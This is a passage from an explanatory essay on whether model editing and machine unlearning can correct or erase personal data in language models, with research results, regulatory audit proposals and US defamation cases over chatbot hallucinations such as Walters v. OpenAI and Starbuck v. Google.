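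The old fact often remains in the weights too. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits that pass the usual tests but let the old answer return in other contexts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, which switches off selected weights, can recover original facts after an edit, including facts not used to train the mask. This may not matter much for rectification if users reliably get the true answer. It matters more for erasure, and for any model that anyone can download and examine.

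It is less obvious how a regulator should decide that an edit has worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that deleting one output does not rectify a model that regenerates the error on the next prompt. But *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) points out that nobody can check every possible prompt. A sensible compromise would be to test a large sample of free-form answers, including answers to reworded prompts and in long conversations, and to set a maximum error rate for the company.

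### Facts that should change with the corrected one

If Hood reported the bribes, he was not among the people convicted of paying them, and a chatbot should get both points right. Editing methods are particularly bad at carrying a correction through to its implications. Huang and colleagues found that most methods made the models worse at questions that required several steps of reasoning. In Ren and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 69% for success but less than 9% for portability.

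Newer methods do better but don't solve the problem. *EtCon* (2025), which adds a second stage of training after the edit, reached 26.2% on Llama-3, against 18.8% for the best competing method. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the facts connected to it, which improved scores on multi-step questions by 9.4% relative to the best earlier method, but someone has to list those connected facts first. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models apply new knowledge better if they learn it from a background story than from isolated statements. In Hood's case, that suggests training the model on a short account of the whole scandal, which is closer to OpenAI's "further training" than to ROME.

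An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. An edit attached to Jonathan Turley's name would probably not have kept him off ChatGPT's list of harassers, because it would take effect only after the model had generated his name. Like a name filter, an edit could also miss questions that describe a person without naming them.

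### When there is nothing true to write

An edit replaces one statement with another. For Oste, the replacement would be a date, but there is no true crime to substitute for the murders that ChatGPT attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. An edit also needs a specific error to replace, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that randomly generated text rarely provides one. A model edited to output that Holmen has no murder conviction could still falsely accuse him of fraud. And a chatbot that volunteered "Holmen has never murdered anyone" would be accurate but still harmful to him.

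In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) compared three replacements an edit could write for a fact. They used a version of Llama-2-7B trained on made-up writers, so they knew exactly what it had learned about them. They edited the answers to a tenth of the questions about these writers.

When ROME used the word "dummy" as the new answer, it made the model statistically similar to one that had never learned about those authors. But the model scored only 0.15 on everything else, against 0.61 for the comparison model. When the new answer was wrong, or was evasive but acknowledged the question, ROME damaged the model so badly that it often produced no output. The wrong answer worked best with a method that changes only the prompt, but a wrong answer would be useless for a real person because it replaces one false statement with another.

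The wording of a refusal matters. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that edits towards randomly chosen "I don't know" sentences led to answers that were misleading or didn't mention the person in the question. Results were better when the model first wrote a refusal tailored to each question. For Holmen, that might be a statement that the chatbot has no reliable information about him, which is true and covers the fraud as well as the murders.

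*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for editing a model to answer "Unknown" to questions about one well-known person, such as Jackie Chan. The method collects facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, turns them into prompts, and forces the edits for all the prompts to point in a similar direction. Across 100 people, the share of questions about the target that Llama 3 8B answered correctly fell from 79.6% to 15.9%. General abilities barely changed, but accuracy on closely related facts dropped from 90.7% to 72.2%. The method worked less well when a question described the person without naming them.

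The result for Jackie Chan is respectable but hard to transfer to Holmen. A private man probably has no Wikidata entry, so the company would have to write the questions itself, including questions about crimes the model has not yet falsely attributed to him. Han and colleagues also suppressed true facts that the model had learned well. Their tests do not measure whether a model can be stopped from generating false claims about someone like Holmen, about whom it has learned almost nothing.

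Changing how a model treats unfamiliar names in general may be a more promising approach. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in models' internal activity that indicate whether they recognise a name. The researchers could make a model refuse questions about familiar people, or invent details about unfamiliar ones, by strengthening or weakening these directions. If ChatGPT produced the murder story because it wrongly treated Holmen's name as familiar, a better threshold for recognition would help him and everyone else in his position, including people who never complain.

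It would also avoid a side effect of individual edits. If the weights held nothing about Holmen before, an edit that makes the model refuse to discuss him would add something specific to him. On the EDPB's view that weights can contain personal data, the company might then be storing more about him than when he complained. The edit could also reveal that he had complained, a drawback CNIL also sees in a blacklist.

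### Thousands of requests

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card. A company that argues retraining is too expensive would find it harder to argue the same about this kind of edit.

Many edits together can damage a model, because each one slightly shifts the values of other keys and the shifts add up. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's success rate in free-form answers fell to 0.1% on all three models they tested. A fine-tuning method kept between 23% and 53% of its corrections, but Llama-3-8b then got almost every unrelated question wrong. Early edits suffer most, as *HiEdit* (2026) also observes in sequences of up to 20,000 edits, so the people who complained first would lose their corrections first, without being told.

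Gu and colleagues' method largely avoids this collapse. It keeps a running average and a measure of spread for the signals behind all edits so far, and uses both to rescale each new edit. After two million edits, four models with 6 to 8 billion weights still gave the right answer for 81% to 83% of the edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *More Edits, More Stable* that removing the rescaling makes such methods collapse, and found that with rescaling, early edits can help later ones.

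These results contradict the general claim that editing cannot scale, but they have limits. Gu and colleagues checked general abilities after 20,000 edits, not after two million. The method scored only 29% to 36% on multi-step questions after about 17,000 edits. The largest model they edited had 27 billion weights. Results also vary unexpectedly between papers. For AlphaEdit on Llama-3 and the same set of questions, Gu and colleagues report 74% success after 20,000 edits, while *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 2% after 7,000. Batch size may explain part of the difference, since Gu and colleagues made 100 edits at a time.

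Suppose 10,000 people asked a company for corrections and 83% of the edits worked. About 1,700 people would still find the false statement, and the company would have to identify them. Testing each person's edit with 20 questions would take 200,000 questions after every round of edits, which software could easily handle. The company could then use a filter or a search as a backup where edits failed. It would need to repeat the process for each new model, because an edit fits only the weights it was computed for.

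Some people would need several corrections. ROME attaches every edit about a person to the key for their name, so a second edit about Oste changes the same value as the first. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for editing several facts about one subject. The method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

The company would also have to check that a requested correction is true before editing the model. Meng and colleagues used false statements in their tests, and the formula inserts these as easily as true ones. If the company accepted requests without evidence, people could use them to insert lies about someone they resent or to hide their own criminal records.

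A company that runs its own chatbot may have little reason to edit the model's weights, because it can supply the correction in the prompt instead. Ren and colleagues compared editing with a simple system that looks up the corrected fact and adds it to the prompt. On the DeepSeek reasoning model, the lookup succeeded in 90% of cases after successive corrections, against 46% for AlphaEdit, and scored 45% against 8% for portability. It also left other answers unchanged, but made responses somewhat slower. Huang and colleagues likewise got better corrections by putting the fact into the prompt than by changing the weights, although the model was then more likely to abandon the correct answer when a user insisted it was wrong.

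Editing has an advantage for models that other people download, because the correction is part of the file and nobody has to install a filter. It would suit an error that a model repeats reliably, which the developer could fix before release. Hood's case seems to fit, but the false claim that he was convicted is part of an event with several people and roles. AlphaEdit performed much worse when Ren and colleagues tested it on events of that kind instead of single facts.

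## Removing a person's data from the weights

Model editing replaces an old statement with a new one, but someone who asks for erasure under Article 17 wants data deleted. The closest technical equivalent is unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if its developer had never used certain data. OpenAI told Canada's privacy regulators that unlearning is not currently feasible for its models. Whether OpenAI is right depends partly on how strictly one defines unlearning.

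### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose Marit Oste asks a company to delete the newspaper profile that gives her birthday. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The company can delete the profile and train a new model from scratch on the retain set. The profile cannot have influenced the new weights, because the new model was never trained on it.

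However, training starts from random weights and uses the documents in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore compare distributions, meaning all the models a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Unlearning is exact if training on everything and then unlearning the forget set gives the same distribution as training without the forget set.

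Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ slightly. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) gives the usual definition. Let B be any set of possible models, P(B) the probability that unlearning produces a model in B, and Q(B) the probability that retraining does. Then for every B,

P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ and Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

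For Oste, let B contain every model that gives her birthday as 12 October, the true day. If retrained models guess at random, Q(B) is 1/365, or 0.27%. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, an unlearned model has at most a 0.30% chance of giving the true day, so hardly any trace of the profile can remain. With ε at 3, the limit is 5.5%, twenty times the chance from a random guess. With ε at 50, e^ε has 22 digits, so the calculated limit is far above 100% and the definition provides no guarantee.

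### Retraining only part of the system

Retraining a large model for every request would be absurdly expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get exact unlearning, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated). It works like this:

1. The company divides its training data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
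3. It feeds in each shard a slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before adding the next slice.
4. When a user asks something, all 20 models answer and the software takes a majority vote.
5. When someone requests deletion, the company finds the slice with the document, goes back to the copy it saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there.

With S shards of R slices each, processing a single deletion is at best (R + 1)S/2 times as fast as retraining everything, or 510 times as fast for 20 shards of 50 slices. The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because eight requests affect about seven of the 20 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping data. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage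 points because each model had so little data to learn from.

Starting from models already trained on other data could reduce that loss to about two points. This would not help Oste, because a chatbot's developer would have used her profile in that initial training.

SISA is less useful for people who appear throughout the training data. Oste's profile is in one shard, but articles about Max Schrems would be in all 20, so erasing his data would mean retraining every model. A company also has to adopt SISA before training. No chatbot maker is known to have done so, and 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the data would probably make a poor chatbot.

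### Training in reverse

Most unlearning methods for language models train the finished model a little more. The simplest, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set (the data to be removed), whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower the loss. If the model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.05, it is about 3. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent can keep raising it long after the answer has become improbable, and ruin the model in the process.

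Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, compared gradient ascent with three methods meant to prevent this. In the table, L is the average loss, F the forget set and R the retain set. F′ is the forget set with each answer replaced by "I don't know" or something similar. D measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's.

| Method | What the software minimises | Intended effect |
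|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) | The old answers become improbable |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) | The model also keeps its other answers |
| KL minimisation | −L(F) + D(R) | The model also keeps its other predictions, right or wrong |
| Preference optimisation | L(F′) + L(R) | The model learns to decline the questions |

None of these methods needs to know which weights hold the information, because the calculation covers all of them.

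### Two hundred invented authors

To test the methods, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained two small models on this data. The authors existed nowhere else, so the models could only have learned about them from it. The researchers then tried to make the models forget two, ten or twenty authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). For comparison, they trained reference models on only the remaining authors.

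One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. For questions like the one about her genre, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer, in new wording, with that of wrong ones such as "romance":

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The researchers adjusted each probability for the length of the answer. A model that has learned about Montenegro strongly favours the right answer, so its ratio is low. They calculated the ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with a reference model that had never learned about them. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means that the unlearned model can be told apart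 from the reference model.

The methods did badly. When Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors from Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01. When they tried to remove more authors, some versions of the model scored well but had become useless. One answered a question about an author's plans with "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". A model that outputs nonsense can get an excellent forget quality because it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the researchers always reported forget quality together with a score for the model's remaining abilities.

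Using the unlearning method gradient difference to remove ten invented authors also made the model much worse at answering questions about the other invented authors. Its performance fell less on questions about real authors and hardly at all on general facts. Maini and colleagues find it unsurprising that unlearning biographies can lead to wrong answers about Barack Obama.

### What newer methods achieve

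Results on the same test have improved greatly. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. That score is less conclusive than it looks, because two authors means only 40 questions. By the formula Maini and colleagues give, the two distributions would have to differ by about 30 percentage points somewhere for the test to detect a difference. For one real person and 20 questions, they would have to differ by about 43 points.

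*BLADE* (2026) measured removal differently, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the answers of a model with about 3 billion weights after each of eight methods had been used to remove information about two authors. Answers were scored from 0 to 2. For what the model still revealed about the two authors, where lower is better, gradient ascent scored 1.34 and the paper's new method scored 0.01. For facts the model was supposed to keep, where higher is better, both scored about 1.85. So it is now possible to make a small model stop answering questions about two people with very little visible damage.

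It is unclear how far this applies to real people. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and much of the evidence therefore shares its main simplification. The models learned about the invented authors at the very end of their training, from one tidy set of questions, whereas a model learns about a real person early on, from scattered pages that also mention other people. *PPU-Bench* (2026) is more realistic in this respect because it tests the removal of facts that a model already holds about public figures, but it covers only models that process pictures as well as text.

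### Whether the data come back

Companies keep training their models after release, and this can undo unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two methods removed hazardous technical knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, but modest further training brought accuracy on the forgotten questions back up by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions of the model regained little, but they had also lost their general abilities. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that further training restored nearly all of the lost performance for every method it tested.

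Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The tests for *BLADE*, for example, trained the model on the same data it had forgotten, and any model would learn something from that, even one that had never processed the data. A fair test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison and reports that its method resists relearning better than older methods but not as well as retraining does.

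*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content tended to return after training on harmless data that did not contain it, so the information must have survived in the weights in some form. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) may explain why. It found that existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity and leave the fainter ones nearly unchanged.

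Compression is another risk. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it needs less memory, and earlier research found that this can bring back some of the general knowledge the model had unlearned. Personal details seem safer. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rounding barely restores details such as addresses, perhaps because a model stores facts about different people largely separately. The paper adds that other methods may still recover these details.

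A company that runs its own chatbot can manage this problem by repeating the unlearning after each update, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes a way to do so that takes little compute. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot control how others train it later, so a promise that Oste's data will stay deleted would be unreliable.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

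In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two different aims. Removal means that certain training data no longer influence the weights. Suppression means that the model, or the software around it, is less likely to output certain content. Filters are a form of suppression. Gradient ascent and related methods are too, unless someone can show that the resulting weights resemble those of a model retrained without the data.

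Suppressing a model's output about a person can leave their data in the weights. A filter even requires the company to keep the information somewhere, so that the filter can recognise what to block. Removing the data also does not guarantee that the model will stop producing it. A model may generate a person's telephone number even if its developer removed every document containing it from the training data, because the model has learned what telephone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, probably because those pictures include people's holiday photos from Disney World. A retrained model may also infer someone's illness by combining details in the prompt with what it learned about similar people.

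Whether removal or suppression matters more depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used her blog without permission may be satisfied with removal, whatever the model later says about her. Arve Hjalmar Holmen cares about what his neighbours could read. Bogen and colleagues think that suppression is often what people really want, and that regulators should expect reasonable efforts rather than perfect results.

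Several of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that benefit if regulators expect less. But the argument doesn't rest on their authority, and the Mickey Mouse example is hard to dispute. The argument also works against the companies, because if a regulator decides that Article 17 covers personal data in the weights, a company cannot present a filter as removal. Judging by the results since, the prediction that unlearning would probably not improve much "anytime soon" has been less accurate for suppression than for removal.

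### When no document states the falsehood

Removal works on what Bogen and colleagues call observed information, meaning data that the training software processed. Models also produce latent information, which they derive from patterns across many documents. Oste's true birthday was observed if the company's data included the newspaper profile. The false date of 19 May 1968 was not observed, and no document stated that Holmen had murdered his sons, so there is no record of either claim to put in the forget set.

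The formal definition of exact unlearning adds to the difficulty because it requires only that the model be like one trained without certain data. A model trained on nothing about Holmen might still generate a murder story when someone enters his name. A company could therefore achieve exact unlearning, with ε and δ both at zero, and leave the false statement as likely as before.

What removal would do for a false statement depends on where it came from:

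- If ten websites had copied a misprint of Oste's birthday, the company could remove those ten pages, keep the correct profile and retrain. Bogen and colleagues mention correction by removing wrong data and retraining on the right data, and this is the case it suits.
- For Brian Hood, removal might get rid of the false conviction, but only by taking out the true reports that he exposed the bribes.
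- For Holmen, the training data may have included his town and his three sons. Without those details the model could still invent a crime, although readers would find it harder to recognise him in the story.

A company might instead put the false story into the forget set and use gradient ascent to make it improbable. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls the mistake of trying to remove something the model never learned "out-of-knowledge unlearning". It disturbs the weights for no benefit and substantially degrades the model's general abilities. Like an edit, it would also deal with only one version of the story.

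The same paper describes the opposite mistake, in which a request leaves out something the model has memorised. People cannot see what a model holds about them, so they can easily make both mistakes in a single request.

Of the four methods, preference optimisation is the most useful for Holmen, because it trains the model to decline a question and doesn't require a document to remove. Bogen and colleagues would call this suppression, but that matters less if the weights contain nothing about the alleged crime.

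Little research tests this situation. *PPU-Bench* mentions OFFSIDE, a benchmark for unlearning misinformation that uses football transfer rumours. Its designers first train the rumours into the model, so they are testing the removal of false statements learned from training data. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that in several prominent benchmarks for models that process pictures, the models had never properly learned the facts whose erasure researchers were measuring. A company could make the same error in good faith and report that it had erased a false statement that was never in its weights.

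### OpenAI's claim that it cannot untrain a model

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI said it could not untrain its models because they do not store copies of what they learn from. It said training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of any piece of data is "diffused and compounded" across the weights. OpenAI also said it has no record of which data changed which weights.

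The claim that a model holds no copies of its training data is too broad, because researchers have extracted long passages of books almost word for word from other companies' models. The point that each training step depends on the earlier ones is correct. Bourtoule and colleagues give the same reason why nobody can simply subtract a document from a trained model, so they retrain from saved earlier versions of the model instead.

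The missing record matters less than OpenAI suggests, because gradient-based methods calculate how to change each weight. They need a forget set and access to the weights, both of which OpenAI could arrange for at least some requests. However, they don't guarantee that the data are gone. OpenAI could fairly have told the regulators that it cannot prove removal from an existing model, and that the available methods might damage answers about other people. But "not currently feasible" is too strong if it means that nothing can be done to the weights.

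OpenAI's conduct also shows that a company can remove a person's data if it is willing to wait for a new model. After a valid request, OpenAI leaves the person's details out of future training. For the data that OpenAI finds and excludes, this has the same effect as retraining from scratch, provided the new model does not build on an old one.

A regulator handling a complaint about a current model would have reason to ask for evidence beyond OpenAI's explanation, such as the results of applying a recent unlearning method to that model.

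### What proof of erasure a regulator could ask for

A regulator cannot verify erasure by inspecting the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the same data can lead to different weights and different data can lead to the same weights. The evidence has to come from how the company made the model and how the model behaves.

If a company says it retrained without Oste's profile, the regulator could ask for the search terms it used to find documents about her, a list of what it removed, and an inventory of the remaining training files with a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector who has the profile could then check that it is not in the inventory. The regulator should also ask whether the new model started from an older model's weights or learned from text an older model generated, since her data could have survived either way.

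Approximate methods need a different check. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, developed a test that can disprove claims made for a method. The auditor randomly chooses half of a pool of data batches, has the software train on them along with the other data and then unlearn them, and tries to guess from the finished model which batches were used for training. If unlearning worked perfectly, about half the guesses would be right. The more often the auditor guesses correctly, the higher the minimum possible value of ε.

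In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical proof passed the audit. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, the lower bound on ε often exceeded 50 or 60, which is too high for the definition to guarantee anything. Passing does not prove that a method works, because a better audit might find a failure that this one missed.

The test requires too many rounds of training to run on a model the size of ChatGPT's. A regulator could instead have the company run it on a much smaller model with the same unlearning method, and treat the result as evidence about the method in general. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also note that a dishonest company can game some other checks, which rely on planted data. Inspectors should therefore choose the test data themselves and preferably not tell the company which deletion requests are tests.

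For an individual complaint, the regulator could have the company compare the model's answers about the complainant with those about an invented person, before and after unlearning. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which concerns models that process pictures and text, derives a suitable standard from the GDPR's definition of personal data, namely whether what remains can still identify the person or be used to reconstruct their details. The company should repeat the measurements after each update and on any compressed version it offers. It should also include questions about other people to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's answers about them.

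If the first measurement shows nothing specific to the complainant, a certificate of erasure would not be useful, and the regulator would learn more from how often the unfiltered model makes any false accusation.

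## Defamation suits in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, although California and some other states give people narrower rights to correct information about them. Americans falsely accused by chatbots have therefore turned to defamation law. A court hearing such a case must decide what the company's product communicated to someone else, but it does not have to decide whether the model's weights contain the false statement.

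### What a plaintiff has to prove

State laws differ in their details, but the plaintiff (the person who sues) generally has to prove four things:

- a false statement of fact about the plaintiff that would damage their reputation;
- publication, which means that at least one other person received the statement;
- fault on the defendant's part;
- harm, which some states presume if the statement is an especially serious accusation, such as a crime. Lawyers call such a statement defamation per se.

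Marit Oste could not sue for defamation over her birth date. The date of 19 May 1968 is inaccurate personal data, but making a bookbinder three years older does not harm her reputation. Max Schrems would have the same problem. The murders that ChatGPT falsely attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen would easily meet the requirement of harm to reputation, but he read about them on his own screen. In an American court, he would have to show that ChatGPT had also given the story to someone else. The GDPR has neither requirement, but it protects only people, whereas companies can also sue for defamation.

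How much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on who they are. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials can win only by proving "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

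When private individuals sue, states can set a lower standard than for public figures, as long as they require some fault. Most require negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would. Some people are public figures only for a limited purpose, because they have joined a particular public debate.

These rules fit a newspaper, where an editor reads an article before publication. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so it is much less clear whose knowledge or carelessness a court should examine.

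### Walters v OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated American radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, describes what happened when he used ChatGPT:

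1. Riehl pasted parts of the foundation's court complaint into ChatGPT, which generated an accurate summary.
2. He then entered a link to the complaint and asked for a summary of that. ChatGPT's reply was that it had no internet connection and could not retrieve documents.
3. He tried several more times. ChatGPT eventually generated a summary in which the lawsuit was about embezzlement from the foundation, and the accused was its treasurer and chief financial officer, Mark Walters.
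4. Riehl did more research, and within an hour and a half he knew that this was false.

The model was right when the prompt contained the text and wrong when it contained only a web address. Riehl was unusually well placed to notice the error because he already had a copy of the complaint. He also sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, according to law professor Goldman's commentary on the case, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

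Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let the case continue without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). After the two sides had gathered evidence and questioned witnesses, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, ruling that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three reasons, which *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes as independent of one another.

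Cason first held that the text had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, so she asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the text. Riehl had read in ChatGPT's responses that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the foundation's lawsuit began. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings. The think tank AEI notes that OpenAI told users in its terms not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Riehl also had not believed the summary.

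Much of this was specific to one conversation. ChatGPT now searches the web, so a user who asks about a radio host today is unlikely to be told that it cannot go online. Most users also do not have the true document to check. Someone who asked about Holmen would have had only the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Cason's reliance on what Riehl believed is also a little odd, because it would make whether the same words were defamatory depend on who read them. Riehl's disbelief seems to bear more on whether the words did harm than on what they meant.

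Her second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, and he had neither. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters called no one to contradict this. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random. Cason replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

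She was right that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since every newspaper knows that. But Walters could have argued more narrowly that OpenAI should have taken a particular precaution, such as making ChatGPT decline every request to summarise a document it could not open, as it had at first declined Riehl's. The Canadian finding that OpenAI had never measured ChatGPT's accuracy about individuals came a year too late for Walters, but it would also have helped him, because a jury might well think that a reasonable publisher would have measured it.

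Goldman also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against the rest of its industry. As the largest company in the field, OpenAI more or less sets the standard, so it will probably always meet it, while a smaller developer with less money may not.

Negligence would not have been enough for Walters to win, because Cason held that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights and so had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes him as a nationally known public figure, and he had put his audience at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the summary Riehl received would probably be false.

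The last reason was that Walters had suffered no harm. He admitted this when OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath, and said he was not seeking compensation. He then tried to rely on the presumption that a false accusation of crime causes harm, but his admission had rebutted it. He could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia requires plaintiffs to request a correction or retraction first, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

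Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. It does suggest that the plaintiff in a stronger case would be a private person who had asked for a correction and lost something of value because a reader believed the false statement.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, is a public figure like Walters, but he complained before he sued. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August. The amount is secret, according to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes, but they announced that Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI.

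In October 2025 he sued Google in the same court. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, was convicted of assault, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, describes the case as being about Bard, Google's first chatbot, which had linked Starbuck to a white supremacist in 2023. Those statements are not among the 22 statements and matter only as evidence that Google knew it had a problem.

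Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In Delaware, the case can then proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, whereas federal courts require a plausible claim. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), who discussed the ruling in a podcast the following week, consider Delaware's rules unusually permissive. Adams did not have to rule on whether text from an AI can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

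Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the 22 statements. He had alleged that his children and colleagues received them, and that two people had approached him in 2025 about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relied on an answer from the AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly claim that its AI constantly produced fabrications about him and then ask the court to believe this figure. Adams replied that she could not assume the AI was never right, and that it was at least possible that the software recorded its output to users and had reported the number correctly.

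Adams treated Starbuck's theory about bias in the same way. He alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. Google suspected that he had obtained this answer with manipulative prompts. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it. Before any exchange of evidence, she would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming and design" and had described them accurately, which would mean that Google had defamed Starbuck on purpose.

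The ruling is defensible as a decision about what a plaintiff must allege, and Adams expressly left the theory open to another look once the evidence is in. But the theory is a very weak account of how chatbots work. A language model generates sentences about its maker in the same way as it generates sentences about Starbuck. It does not read its own weights while doing so, and a chatbot ordinarily has no access to records of what other users have received. Both "admissions" are probably hallucinations, like the claim about the ex-wife. The exact figure of 2,843,917 is weak evidence, because a model can invent a precise number as easily as a birthday.

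A company could train or instruct its chatbot to disparage its critics. Evidence of this would be in the instructions, the training examples and the staff's emails, which Starbuck can now try to obtain from Google.

His evidence that Google knew about the false statements is better. On 13 December 2023 he posted about Bard's errors on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned the day before. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. The first of the 22 statements was made two days after the second letter.

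Google pointed out that Starbuck had not attached the letters to his complaint, so nobody could tell which statements they were about. Adams noted that Google had not attached them either. The letters may have identified the same false statements and reached the people who could stop them, and those people may have done nothing.

When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff eventually has to prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, which lawyers call bringing the state of mind home. For a newspaper article, those individuals are usually the reporter and the editors. Adams did not decide who they are for a chatbot, but she would not rule out the legal department, because building and managing such a product is "certainly a team effort".

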